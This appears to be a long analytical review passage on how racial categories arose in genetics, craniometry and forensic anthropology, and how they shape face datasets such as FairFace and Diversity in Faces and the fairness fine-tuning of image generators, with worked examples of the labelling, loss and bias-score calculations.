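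The Cambridge statistician and geneticist A. W. F. Edwards accepted the calculation but thought Lewontin had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. *Human genetic diversity* (Edwards, 2003) uses the same frequencies of 30 and 70 per cent, with each person carrying one copy of the gene. Measured by variance instead of entropy, 84 per cent of the variation is within populations. Anyone who guesses a person's population from that gene will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

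If we add 99 more genes with the same frequencies and count how many times each person has the first variant, the average is 30 in one population and 70 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 in both. Almost nobody scores near 50, so we can tell a person's population from the count with hardly any errors. Yet at each of the hundred genes, 84 per cent of the variation is still within populations.

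Edwards showed that the groups can be found without labels. Two people from the same population match at 58 of the hundred genes on average, and two from different populations match at 42, so a program that clusters similar people can recover the two populations. The groups are easier to find in his example because the populations differ more at each gene than Lewontin's races typically did, but using more genes can make up for smaller differences.

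Novembre reconciles Lewontin and Edwards by explaining that they addressed different questions. Lewontin found that a racial label reveals very little about a person's genes at a typical place in the genome. Edwards showed that it is still possible to infer the label from many genes together.

Edwards also rejected the popular claim that two people from one group are almost as different as two people from anywhere in the world, but his own numbers support it more than his rejection suggests. Two people from the same population differ at 42 of the hundred genes on average, and two people drawn at random from both populations combined differ at 50. Using more genes makes the difference easier to detect but not proportionally larger.

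### Accurate sorting and natural kinds

Edwards's argument shows that ancestry can be predicted from genes, but it does not bring back the typologists' races. To classify people accurately, a program only needs genetic differences that add up, and such differences exist at many scales. *Diversity and its causes* cites a study that divided 2,039 British people into 17 genetic subgroups, and remarks that nobody would say Britain has 17 races. If accurate sorting were enough to make a group a natural kind, meaning a division that exists regardless of anyone's purpose, each of those subgroups would be one, and so would the larger groups that contain them.

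Accuracy also depends on whom researchers sample. Software could learn to distinguish London speakers from Glasgow speakers almost perfectly, but Britain has more than two accents, and some speakers from the towns in between would fit neither label. Similarly, a program trained on people from Nigeria, Norway and Japan may make very few errors because its developers left out most of the places where its categories would overlap. The same caution applies to software that assigns race from a face, since it too can combine many weak cues.

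In 2002 the American anthropologist John Relethford estimated that about 13 per cent of the variation in skull measurements was among the major regions of the world, 6 per cent among local populations within those regions, and 81 per cent within local populations. For skin colour the corresponding figures were 88, 3 and 9 per cent. The division for skulls is fairly close to the one Lewontin found for genes, while the division for skin colour is nearly the reverse.

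*Race and global patterns of phenotypic variation* (2009) reports that skull measurements can place people in the right region with high accuracy, because many small differences combine, as in Edwards's example. Skin colour differs greatly between regions, but it changes gradually and fits separate racial categories badly. Natural selection has probably produced the large regional differences in skin colour, and it has given similar dark skin to peoples with very different ancestry. *Multivariate apportionment of global human craniometric diversity* found that some components of skull shape differed between regions more than most genes do.

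According to Novembre, Lewontin warned that grouping people by a trait and then using the same trait to measure how much the groups differ exaggerates the difference. Skin colour is among the first things a viewer notices in a portrait, and by Relethford's figures it is one of the least representative human traits.

### What professional bodies concluded

Evidence was only one reason anthropologists abandoned racial types. The National Library of Medicine also mentions that physiognomy's association with eugenics and the Holocaust made it distasteful. UNESCO (1952) published a statement on race in which anthropologists and geneticists recognised that variation is greater within human groups than between them, two decades before Lewontin quantified it. UNESCO included objections from colleagues who had read the statement. Edwards accused Lewontin of attacking classification for social reasons,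 and warned against basing moral equality on biological similarity, because any dissimilarity would then become an argument for inequality. Edwards was right about the danger, but Lewontin's motives do not determine whether his calculation was correct.

Anthropologists were slow to agree on abandoning racial types. Ross and Williams (2021), in *Ancestry Studies in Forensic Anthropology*, cite a survey presented in 1987 in which half of the biological anthropologists polled still believed in the race concept.

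The 2019 *Statement on Race and Racism* from the main American association of biological anthropologists rejected the division of humanity into distinct continental types or racial genetic clusters. It described race as a system of classification that grew out of European colonialism and supported it. The statement did not deny that populations differ biologically, and it treated race as socially real because racism affects people's health and lives.

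In 2023 the US National Academies gave more practical advice in *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research*. The committee told geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation and to avoid typological thinking when they group people, including any assumption that groups are ranked, internally uniform, sharply distinct or unchanging. Researchers may still group people, but should choose labels that suit the study and explain their choice. Washburn had asked for much the same sixty years earlier.

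### Skulls in forensic work

Forensic anthropologists never stopped classifying skulls by ancestry. When police find unidentified remains, an anthropologist estimates age at death, sex, height and ancestry. In *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains*, Cunha and Ubelaker (2019) defend the ancestry estimate as a way to narrow a search, because many lists of missing persons record ancestry. The anthropologist compares the skull's measurements or visible features with those of reference groups, so the groups in the reference collection limit the possible estimates.

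The field began replacing "race" with "ancestry" in 1992. Ross and Williams searched article titles in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* from 2009 to 2019 and found 20 that used "ancestry" and two that still used "race". The papers grouped people inconsistently. Some compared "black" and "white" samples, while others mixed "Hispanic" with nationalities such as Japanese or Guatemalan. Ross and Williams concluded that mainly the vocabulary had changed, and that many researchers still assumed three continental types.

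They also measured 16 landmarks on the skulls of 397 adults from seven Latin American countries and territories, Spain, and a group of enslaved Africans in Cuba. The Chilean skulls were most like the Spanish ones, Peruvians clustered with the enslaved Africans, and Puerto Ricans were the most distinct. This is good evidence against a single "Hispanic" skull. It is a weaker test of the three continental types, because some samples were small and none came from Asia.

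In 2020 the American anthropologists Jonathan Bethard and Elizabeth DiGangi called on their colleagues to stop estimating ancestry. *Investigating identification disparities in forensic anthropology casework* sets out their reasons. One was that nobody had checked whether the estimates hindered identification, which could happen if investigators gave less attention to remains labelled Black. Another was that the practice encourages people to think of race as biological.

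Kyra Stull and colleagues replied that the race concept is far too simple to describe human variation, but that skeletons can still predict a person's probable social race. *On the persistence of race* explains that they base this defence on correlations between skeletal features and local population distributions. An American's ancestors may have come mainly from West Africa or mainly from north-western Europe, which are far apart, and the categories on a missing-person report partly follow that history. The prediction can therefore work without three fixed races, but the same method might do much worse where people have a different history.

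DiGangi and Bethard answered in 2021 with a more specific objection. They argued that the lists of skull features practitioners score by eye rest on typological assumptions, because researchers have not properly investigated whether the traits are inherited. Stull's defence does not fully answer this objection. A feature can be a useful predictor even if nobody knows why it varies, but without that knowledge it is hard to say where the prediction will fail. A wrong estimate can lead investigators to overlook the right missing person.

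Ross and Williams would have anthropologists keep comparing skulls but change the comparison groups. They recommend estimating "population affinity", a skull's similarity to particular populations whose migrations, marriages and conquests researchers can study. The newer term has spread, though not always with that meaning. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*, a 2025 review of South African practice, uses it for inferring a likely "social race" from the skeleton. According to the review, most anthropologists reject biological race, but medicolegal systems still require a racial classification, and families and police still describe missing people in racial terms.

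## Where do the racial categories in face datasets come from?

A face dataset is a collection of photographs for training or testing software, and many include a label for each person's race, gender or age. Developers have often taken the racial categories from the United States census. Official institutions also influence forensic anthropologists, who still sort skulls by race partly because police and courts ask them to. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* that defining race for anti-discrimination purposes used to be the state's job. Researchers who label faces now make similar decisions.

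### FairFace

Most public face datasets once consisted largely of white faces, and software trained on them did worse on everyone else. To address this, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace*, a dataset of 108,501 photographs, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, balanced across seven racial groups. Shen and colleagues started with the same seven groups.

Kärkkäinen and Joo started with a Census Bureau classification that they called commonly accepted: white, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. The census asked about Latino origin in a separate question, but they counted Latino as a race because it "can be judged from the facial appearance". They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct". Then they dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very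 few photographs of them. The final list thus depended on census categories, the researchers' judgments about appearance, and the photographs people had posted on Flickr. They write that race is not a discrete concept, but every photograph in the dataset got exactly one of seven racial labels.

Kärkkäinen and Joo took some care to avoid stereotypical faces. Other researchers had searched the web for phrases such as "Asian boy", which may return only faces that fit a stereotype. Kärkkäinen and Joo instead labelled 7,125 faces drawn at random, estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped using photographs from the United States and Europe.

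Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the "ground truth", the answer that counts as correct. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the photograph if those workers also disagreed. The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels, ran it on the same photographs, and checked by hand the faces on which it differed from the workers.

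This procedure probably hides more ambiguity than it removes. Suppose a third of all workers would call a certain face white, a third Latino and a third Middle Eastern. Three workers will all give different answers 22 per cent of the time, and this will happen in both rounds only 5 per cent of the time. If two matching answers are enough in both rounds, the face has a 95 per cent chance of getting a label, with no sign that anyone disagreed. A face that 60 per cent of workers see as Latino and 40 per cent as white will be labelled Latino about 65 per cent of the time and white otherwise. The hand check may change some of these labels, but it can't restore the disagreement. Which faces get checked also depends on how the classifier has learned to represent each group.

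Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on 21,000 faces from other sources: tweets from four countries, news photographs, and pictures of protests and other events. Mechanical Turk workers again supplied the labels treated as correct, so accuracy here means agreement with how those workers saw the faces.

| Category | Relation to the census list | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | Kept, without Middle Easterners | 92.8 |
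| Black | Kept | 81.5 |
| East Asian | Separated from Asian | 76.4 |
| Middle Eastern | Separated from white | 74.2 |
| Indian | Separated from Asian | 61.1 |
| Southeast Asian | Separated from Asian | 37.6 |
| Latino | Kept, but as a race | 24.7 |

The classifier was right about only 15 per cent of Southeast Asian faces in the news photographs and 17 per cent of Latino faces in the protest pictures, barely better than the 14 per cent expected from guessing at random among seven groups. It seems to have confused East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, since accuracy rose to 88 per cent when the researchers merged the two groups.

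The Latino category seems to have a deeper problem. As the training set grew from 9,000 faces to the full collection, accuracy on Middle Eastern faces rose from 54 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on Latino faces fell from 28 to 25. More examples don't help if the people in a category have no common appearance, and Latinos may have European, African, Indigenous or Asian ancestors. Kärkkäinen and Joo's claim of consistent accuracy across races is fair for their gender classifier, which was 90 to 99 per cent accurate in every group. But race classification, which assumes that race can be read from a face, was least accurate for Latinos, a category they said anyone could judge from appearance.

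FairFace also used a face embedding to measure how varied its faces were. Its racial groups were only loosely separated, which the paper took as a sign that the dataset contained many untypical faces. But the same test made an older, mostly white dataset look extremely varied. The paper blamed the embedding, which had been trained mainly on white faces and so was better at telling white people apart. The same flaw could make Black faces look more alike than they are, so it matters that Mucher and colleagues did not rely on a face embedding alone.

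### What other databases say about their labels

FairFace is better documented than most face datasets. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 image databases from recent research on face analysis. Thirty-three had a gender label on every image, and 15 of those also had a race label. For nine of the 15, the documentation explained neither where the racial categories came from nor how they were applied, and for three more it explained only how they were applied.

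The other three databases gave a source for their categories, but two of them avoided conventional races. One used skin type, and the other, IBM's Diversity in Faces, used skin colour and facial measurements. Scheuerman and colleagues counted both as race labels. The only conventional list of races with a stated source came from demographic questions that Mechanical Turk workers had answered in the researchers' own experiments. The documentation of these databases often described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length.

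The categories varied widely. One database had two, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection that is no longer available, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" and called them "all the major races in the world". These are essentially the three primary races that Washburn criticised in 1963. Scheuerman and colleagues found no other database that used these terms, so they should not be taken as typical of computer vision.

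MORPH, a collection of photographs from public records, included 33 people whose recorded race differed from one picture to another. Its developers gave each person the majority label or one the team agreed on after looking at the pictures, and used "Other" if neither was possible. They treated the differences as errors to clean up, though these were direct evidence that the people's race depended on who was filling in the form.

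Scheuerman and colleagues want databases to include race, because developers who ignore it also produce systems that work badly for some groups. They ask developers to explain where their categories come from, who did the labelling, and what the labellers' backgrounds were.

### The same labels with different boundaries

Labels could be consistent even if nobody had explained them. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this on four datasets that sort faces into white, Black, East Asian and South Asian. One of the four, FairFace, fits this scheme once its separate East Asian and Southeast Asian groups are combined. They trained a classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the rules the labellers had followed, and then ran all four classifiers on the same faces.

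Each classifier matched its own dataset's labels on 81 to 93 per cent of faces outside its training data. On the other datasets, the average match was 72 to 81 per cent. The racial categories therefore overlap, but the datasets label many faces differently.

To find out why, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. On average, the three classifiers from each dataset agreed with one another slightly more than the original four did, despite being trained on only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu concluded that the labellers of different datasets had followed conflicting rules. The experiment makes small samples an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out gaps in the datasets. If a dataset contains no Ethiopians, none of its three parts will either, and the three classifiers may well classify Ethiopian faces the same way.

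Agreement also varied by category. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges. It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. Black faces may be easier to recognise, or the datasets may include only a narrow range of them. To investigate, the researchers collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups for each racial category.

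| Category suggested by geography | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| White | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East Asian | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Khan and Fu see this as evidence that the categories encode stereotypes. They suggest that datasets drawing heavily on American photographs would include few East Africans, since most African Americans have West or Central African ancestors. The samples were small (27 to 49 photographs per group), but the gaps are large and appear in all four categories.

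Stereotyping isn't the only possible explanation for this disagreement. If human appearance changes gradually across the map, classifiers should disagree most about people from places like Baluchistan, which lies between regions that the labels treat as separate. This would happen even if the training photographs were perfectly representative. On either explanation, classifiers agree less about people near the boundaries of a category than about people at its centre. Whether the categories become racial types depends on what developers do with the people near the boundaries.

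Two of the datasets contain many pictures of each person, and the classifiers tended to disagree about the same people across different pictures, so bad photographs don't explain most of the disagreements. Among faces labelled white, the classifiers were most likely to agree on blond people.

In discussing image generation, Khan and Fu describe a program for sharpening blurry pictures that sometimes made people from minorities look white, because it had learned from mostly white faces. They argue that balancing the training data by race might stop this, but the program might still make a blurred Ethiopian look more like the datasets' usual Black face, and an audit that counted races would record that as a success.

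### IBM's million measured faces

Researchers at IBM tried to avoid racial labels. For *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) took about a million frontal faces from the same Flickr collection that FairFace used. They wanted to find out whether face-recognition training data covered the real range of human faces. They thought age, gender and skin colour were not enough to describe that range, so they used ten "coding schemes" with a total of 47 measures.

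| Coding scheme | What it records |
|---|---|
| Craniofacial distances | Eight short distances, such as the height of the upper lip |
| Craniofacial areas | Twelve heights and widths of the head, face, eyes, nose and mouth |
| Craniofacial ratios | Eight proportions, such as nose width to nose height |
| Facial symmetry | Two comparisons of the left and right halves |
| Facial contrast | Nine differences in colour around the lips, eyes and eyebrows |
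| Skin colour | One angle calculated from the colour of the skin |
| Age | A program's estimate |
| Gender | A program's score from 0 to 1 |
| Subjective annotation | Age and gender according to three crowd workers |
| Pose and resolution | The tilt of the head and the size of the face in the picture |

Merler and colleagues used software to find 68 points on each face, and from these they derived 19 of the 47 landmarks defined by the anthropometrist Leslie Farkas. They took their distance measures from Farkas's 1994 handbook, and their "areas", which are really lengths, from a 2005 study by Farkas and colleagues of facial form in "various ethnic groups/races". Their ratios came from a study of how children's faces change with age, and include the nasal index, which Risley had used to rank castes. The average nasal index in IBM's collection was 0.59, or 59 on Topinard's scale, which he would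 have called narrow.

Measuring faces clearly resembles craniometry, but it does not require a theory of race. Merler and colleagues assigned nobody to a race, and they chose their schemes partly because these gave continuous values instead of categories. They calculated averages for the whole collection and not for racial groups, so no face could count as a good or bad example of its race. They drew no conclusions about character. They did make a mild form of the readable-face assumption, writing that race and ethnicity are among the things "reflected in our faces" and adding facial proportions partly because skin colour alone is a poor predictor of race. Overall, although their project measured people's noses, it relied less on typology than FairFace, which asked workers for their impressions.

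IBM's researchers reintroduced categories when they analysed the results. They measured diversity with entropy, as Lewontin had done for genes. Entropy requires classes, so they divided most measures into about six ranges. They also calculated an evenness score, which is 1 when every range contains the same number of faces. All 28 measures of facial proportions scored about 0.99, well above age and gender, and the researchers concluded that proportions vary more.

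The evenness score of 0.99 on every measure is probably an artefact of IBM choosing ranges that held nearly equal numbers of faces. If a measure follows a bell curve and the researcher cuts it into six ranges of equal width, from three standard deviations below the average to three above, the evenness is only about 0.8. The entropy of the gender score had a related problem. It was equivalent to 4.4 equal classes, which Merler and colleagues thought might reflect "sub-classes" of gender, but a program that was unsure about many faces could produce the same figure.

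The dataset drew objections over consent before anyone had much chance to test its scientific value. IBM had used only photographs with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but in March 2019 NBC News reported that photographers and the people in their pictures had not known about the project. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy law, and in June of that year the company said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. None of these events depended on whether the measurements were typological.

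### Race inside a measure of skin colour

Measuring a trait such as skin tone does not always keep race out. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu et al., 2025), a fairness evaluation from TikTok, tested nine text-to-image models and used a program to assess the skin tone of the people in the pictures. Colour alone is unreliable because dim light makes skin look darker, so the program also used information about the structure of the face.

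They first used RealisticVision v5.1, a modified version of Stable Diffusion, to generate faces from six groups: European, Asian, Pacific Islander, African, South Asian and Native American. They varied the age, sex, build and lighting in the prompts. They then trained a network to tell the groups apart, using 2,000 pictures per group. They combined the facial features the network had learned with the main colours of the skin, and trained the final classifier on faces that people had already rated for skin tone. Its loss had separate terms for errors in skin tone and in group.

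Jin and colleagues took five of the groups from the federal standards behind the census and added South Asians. They describe the categories as a social definition of race, not a biological one, and nothing in their method contradicts that. But they also write, inaccurately, that they used the categories only to ensure a baseline of diversity in the data. The network learned to sort faces by these groups, and what it learned affects the skin tone that each face receives. Two people with identical skin could get different results because one has a nose or jaw that the network associates with Africans.

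The classifier may still be good at imitating human judgement, since people probably do something similar. On TikTok's collection of synthetic faces, its precision was 0.90, with any answer within one step on a ten-step scale counted as correct. An earlier method scored 0.36, but it only matches the average skin colour to the nearest shade and learns nothing from human ratings, so the comparison does not show how much the facial features helped.

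Those features are also a problem because they came from RealisticVision v5.1, one of the nine models under evaluation. The classifier therefore learned what a Native American or a Pacific Islander looks like from a generator that Jin and colleagues found had the second-worst score for skin-tone bias.

They also tested whether the pictures matched prompts such as "an Asian firefighter". They grouped skin tones into five bands, one of which is called "Yellow". On average, gender failed to match 3 per cent of the time and skin tone 67 per cent of the time. They blame inaccurate captions in the models' training data. But to count a mismatch, they must have had some idea of the skin tone an Asian firefighter ought to have, and Asian people have many skin tones. This typical-form assumption could account for part of the error.

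### Inferring character and inferring race

The case against software that infers character from faces differs from the case against software that infers race.

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a classifier could distinguish identity photographs of convicted men from those of other men with almost 90 per cent accuracy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that, in Wu and Zhang's published examples, the convicts were frowning and the other men seemed to be smiling slightly. The classifier could have learned to detect expressions. Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane argued more broadly in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) that machine learning has carried discredited physiognomic ideas back into the scientific literature. Scheuerman and colleagues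 mention a commercial example, Faception, a company that has tried to judge people's intelligence and criminality from their faces.

These are strong objections to the explanatory assumption, but none of FairFace, Diversity in Faces and INFELM makes it. Stark and Hutson's definition of physiognomic AI also covers race labels, but that alone does not make the objections apply to them. Nothing about a face corresponds to being a criminal, whereas observers agree fairly well about who looks Black or East Asian, at least for people who are typical of those categories.

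In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue that the racial taxonomies common in machine learning are American and suit other places badly, particularly Europe, where race categories are not in common use. They add that these taxonomies erase people of mixed race and encourage essentialism. FairFace supports much of this criticism, since its labels work best for white and Black, the oldest categories in American racial classification, and its one-label rule leaves no place for a mixed background. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) similarly describes the categories as unstable social constructions.

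*Position* proposes that researchers drop race as a category and instead study the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality, with help from the communities affected. INFELM shows how hard that can be, because it measures a trait but uses a method that reintroduces race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) warns against replacing race with race-like categories that software finds automatically.

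Some of the most serious objections to inferring race apply even when the inference is accurate. Scheuerman and colleagues report that authorities in China have used software trained to pick out people who look like Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority subject to mass detention. Such a program would be more dangerous if it were shown to be accurate. Better categories would not answer this objection, which would stand even if everyone involved thought of ethnicity as a social convention.

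### Do the labels record only perceived race?

Defenders of race labels can reply that the labels record only perceived race. This is reasonable to record, because an employer who discriminates on the basis of a photograph acts on how the applicant looks, whatever the applicant's ancestry or identity. Generated faces have no ancestry or identity, so perceived race is the only kind they can have.

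The reply fits some uses of FairFace well. *FineFACE* (2024) describes a gender classifier whose developers kept the race labels out of training and used them only to check whether it made more mistakes on some groups than on others. For this purpose, the labels only need to reflect how the faces looked to some observers.

It fits less well when the task is to predict race. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists FairFace's task as classifying race, gender and age. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) used FairFace's labels to test how well models that process both images and text could name a person's race. A model that answered "half of viewers would say Latino and half white" might describe perception accurately, but it could not be counted as correct, because the test allows only one right answer per face.

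FairFace's own construction also goes beyond recording how faces look to people. Kärkkäinen and Joo describe their labels as annotations of "physical race". They reduced the workers' votes on each face to a single label and then corrected some of the labels. If they had aimed to record perception, they would have kept the split votes and had little to correct, since workers can't easily be wrong about how a face looks to them.

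Developers can also treat a perception as a fact. *Facing Identity* describes Giggle, an app for women that used face analysis to decide whether a new user was "objectively" a woman before letting her in. Its operators took a user's face as proof of her gender rather than as a sign of how other people saw her. Developers do the same with race when they treat a classifier's "Black" or "Asian" label as the person's real race.

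Even a label that records only how a face is perceived is incomplete without a record of who perceived it that way. Khan and Fu cite studies in which observers agreed less about people who were neither white nor Black, and in which an observer's own identity affected the answer. They also note that someone who counts as Black in the United States may not in Brazil. FairFace contains faces from many countries, but its labels don't include where the annotators lived or how many of them disagreed.

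## How does fairness fine-tuning turn a race label into a training signal?

The labels on FairFace's photographs can change an image generator that is never given the photographs. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled faces, ran it on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, and adjusted the generator until the classifier's counts came close to the mix they wanted. This early fairness fine-tuning method, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024, has been influential. Later researchers have borrowed its prompts and racial groups, and several treat it as the method to outperform.

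### From seven categories to four

Shen and colleagues write that they started from "the eight race categories" in FairFace, but the dataset has seven and they list only seven, so "eight" is probably a slip. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a later study that uses a FairFace classifier, also counts seven.

Shen and colleagues reduced the seven race categories to four because the classifiers confused some of them. They combined East Asian and Southeast Asian into Asian, merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino into a class they abbreviated to WMELH, and kept Black and Indian unchanged. The confusion was predictable, since FairFace's own classifier had recognised only a quarter of Latino faces.

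The merger changed what counts as fair. With seven groups, equal shares would give Indian faces 14 per cent of the pictures and the three groups inside WMELH a combined 43 per cent. With four classes, Indian faces and WMELH each get 25 per cent. A generator can also hit the target exactly with only white faces in the WMELH quarter, so the objective doesn't require any Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

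Figures from a later method suggest how much this can hide. In *FairGen*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted the groups separately in 1,000 pictures of "a worker" from Stable Diffusion 2.1. White people made up 71 per cent, and Middle Eastern, Latino, Black and Indian people 3 to 4 per cent each. But they evaluated their own remedy with the four merged classes, which put Middle Eastern and Latino faces together with the white faces that outnumbered each of them about twenty to one. *Embedding Arithmetic* instead combined the two Asian categories, dropped two of the remaining six, and kept white, Black, Asian and Indian.

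### One round of training

Each round starts with the prompt "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", with the occupation taken from a list of a thousand. The generator makes a batch of pictures (32 in the race experiments), each from different starting noise. A frozen copy of the original model makes a second batch from the same prompt and noise, for comparison. Software crops the largest face in each picture in the first batch, and the classifier gives that face a probability for each of its four classes. The racial count excludes pictures without a face.

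If the batch has too many faces in one class, Shen and colleagues have to decide which ones to change. They use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one arrangement into another. Let pᵢ be the classifier's probabilities for face i. A target u is a list with a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other. Among all the ways σ of matching faces to targets, the procedure picks the one that minimises the total distance:

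Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a batch of four faces that should contain two of each.

| Face | Probability of A | Target | Loss, −ln (probability of target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | A | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.7 | B | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | B | 0.51 |

Ignoring a constant factor, the distances in this matching are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.4. Giving A to face 3 instead of face 2 would raise the total to 1.6, and every other matching has an even higher total. So face 3 gets target B, although the classifier labels it A, because two other faces fill the quota for A. A target specifies what the picture should become, without implying that face 3 "really" belongs to B.

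The actual method lets the quota vary. It considers every set of targets that a random draw from the target distribution could produce, matches each set to the faces as closely as possible, and averages the results (or approximates the average when there are many classes). With four faces and even odds, there are 16 possible draws. Face 1 gets A in 15 of them, face 2 in 11, face 3 in 5 and face 4 in 1. Each face then takes its most frequent target, yᵢ, and that target's frequency becomes the face's confidence, cᵢ. Faces with confidence below a threshold C (0.8 in the race experiments) do not count in that round.

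Under this rule, faces 2 and 3 would both drop out of the example, each with a confidence of 11/16, or 0.69. The rule excludes a smaller proportion of faces from larger batches. In the gender experiments, which use batches of 24 and two classes, it excludes the four faces in the middle of the ranking. Confidence here means how certain a face's target is, given its rank in the batch, so a face can pass the threshold even when the classifier is quite unsure about it.

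The remaining faces enter what Shen and colleagues call the distributional alignment loss:

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × (−ln pᵢ(yᵢ))

N is the number of faces, pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to face i's target, and the bracketed term is 1 for faces that pass the threshold and 0 for the others. −ln p is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the target's probability is high and grows quickly as that probability falls. If all four faces in the simplified example pass the threshold, the loss is 0.51, and face 3 contributes more than half of it.

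The loss therefore assumes that races are fixed kinds. Every target is a single class, so the loss never rewards a face for staying between two. An ambiguous face needs the least change to cross the border, and training pushes it into whichever class is short. The researchers admit that their method does little for people of mixed background, but this slightly understates the problem, because the loss works against faces that the classifier scores as mixed. Since −ln p reaches zero only when p is 1, a face already on the right side of the border still gets a small push away from it. Whether that makes the faces of a group more alike has to be measured.

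### Holding the rest of the picture in place

On its own, the alignment loss would let the generator change anything at all that altered the classifier's output. Two further losses restrain it. One compares each new picture, xᵢ, with the picture oᵢ that the frozen model made from the same noise:

L_img = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1 − cos(CLIP(xᵢ), CLIP(oᵢ))) + (1 − cos(DINO(xᵢ), DINO(oᵢ)))]

CLIP and DINO are networks that turn a picture into an embedding. CLIP was trained on pictures with captions, and DINO on pictures alone. The loss is zero when each network gives the old and new pictures embeddings that point in the same direction, because the cosine between them is then 1.

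In the race experiments, the weight on this loss is 6 when the original picture already belongs to the target class, which discourages almost any change. When the class needs to change, the weight is 3.6 outside the face and about 1.1 on the face. The objective therefore favours changing a repairer's race while keeping his overalls and workshop the same, the opposite of what we would expect under the explanatory assumption. It can't guarantee that result, and Shen and colleagues caution that CLIP and DINO may be biased.

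The other loss keeps faces realistic:

L_face = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − max_F cos(emb(faceᵢ), emb(F)))

Here emb is a face-recognition embedding and F ranges over photographs of real people, taken from FairFace in the race experiments. (The published formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum, but a minimum would select the least similar photograph, and the text describes the closest.) This part of the method looks least like typology, because it draws a generated face towards a real person of any race rather than towards the average of a group. But its weight is only 0.1 in the race experiments.

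The total loss is

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

where the two λs are the weights. To reduce it, the software has to work out how each adjustable number in the text encoder affected the loss, tracing the effect back through about twenty rounds of noise removal. The exact calculation was useless in practice. Every round feeds the next, so the effects multiply, and in one test the loss had not fallen after 1,000 steps. Shen and colleagues instead treat the input to each round as fixed and give all rounds equal weight. They call this adjusted direct finetuning and abbreviate it to adjusted DFT. The company Runway uses the same initials for its "diversity finetuned" models, which work quite differently, so it is safer to spell out both names.

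### What the bias score measures

After training, Shen and colleagues tested the generator on 50 occupations that it had not trained on, using separately trained classifiers. For K groups with shares fᵢ, their bias score is

bias = (2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|, summed over pairs i < j

If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the largest group differs from each of the others by 0.6, and the other three pairs don't differ. The score is therefore (3 × 0.6) / 6, or 0.30. The maximum for K classes is 2/K, which is 1 for two genders, 0.50 for four racial classes and 0.25 for the eight combinations of gender and race. Because the maximums differ, scores can't be compared directly across these columns. A combined score of 0.21, for example, is close to the worst possible.

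| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.50) | Gender and race combined (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| After gender training | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| After race training | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| After joint training | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Race training alone cut the race score from 0.42 to 0.12 but left the gender score slightly higher. Joint training did best in all three columns, with a race score of 0.09. That score is better than it looks, because small samples are usually uneven by chance. A generator that picked among the four classes with equal odds would still average about 0.06 on the 80 pictures per occupation used to evaluate race.

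Of the four earlier methods in the comparison, the one that adds a sentence asking for diversity to the prompt got the lowest race score, 0.35.

The effect is much weaker on prompts that don't follow the training template. On 40 captions from a web collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", joint training reduced the race score only from 0.39 to 0.30. Given a prompt for a beautiful painting of a woman, the retrained model produced more Asian women but no more Black or Indian ones. Shen and colleagues lowered the score for prompts with unusual styles and settings from 0.37 to 0.19 by training on a wider range of prompts.

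The score depends only on group shares. A generator that produced just four faces, one for each class, and repeated each 20 times would get a perfect score of zero. The quality measures reported with the score wouldn't detect this repetition, because they compare a picture with its prompt or with the original picture, not with other pictures of the same group.

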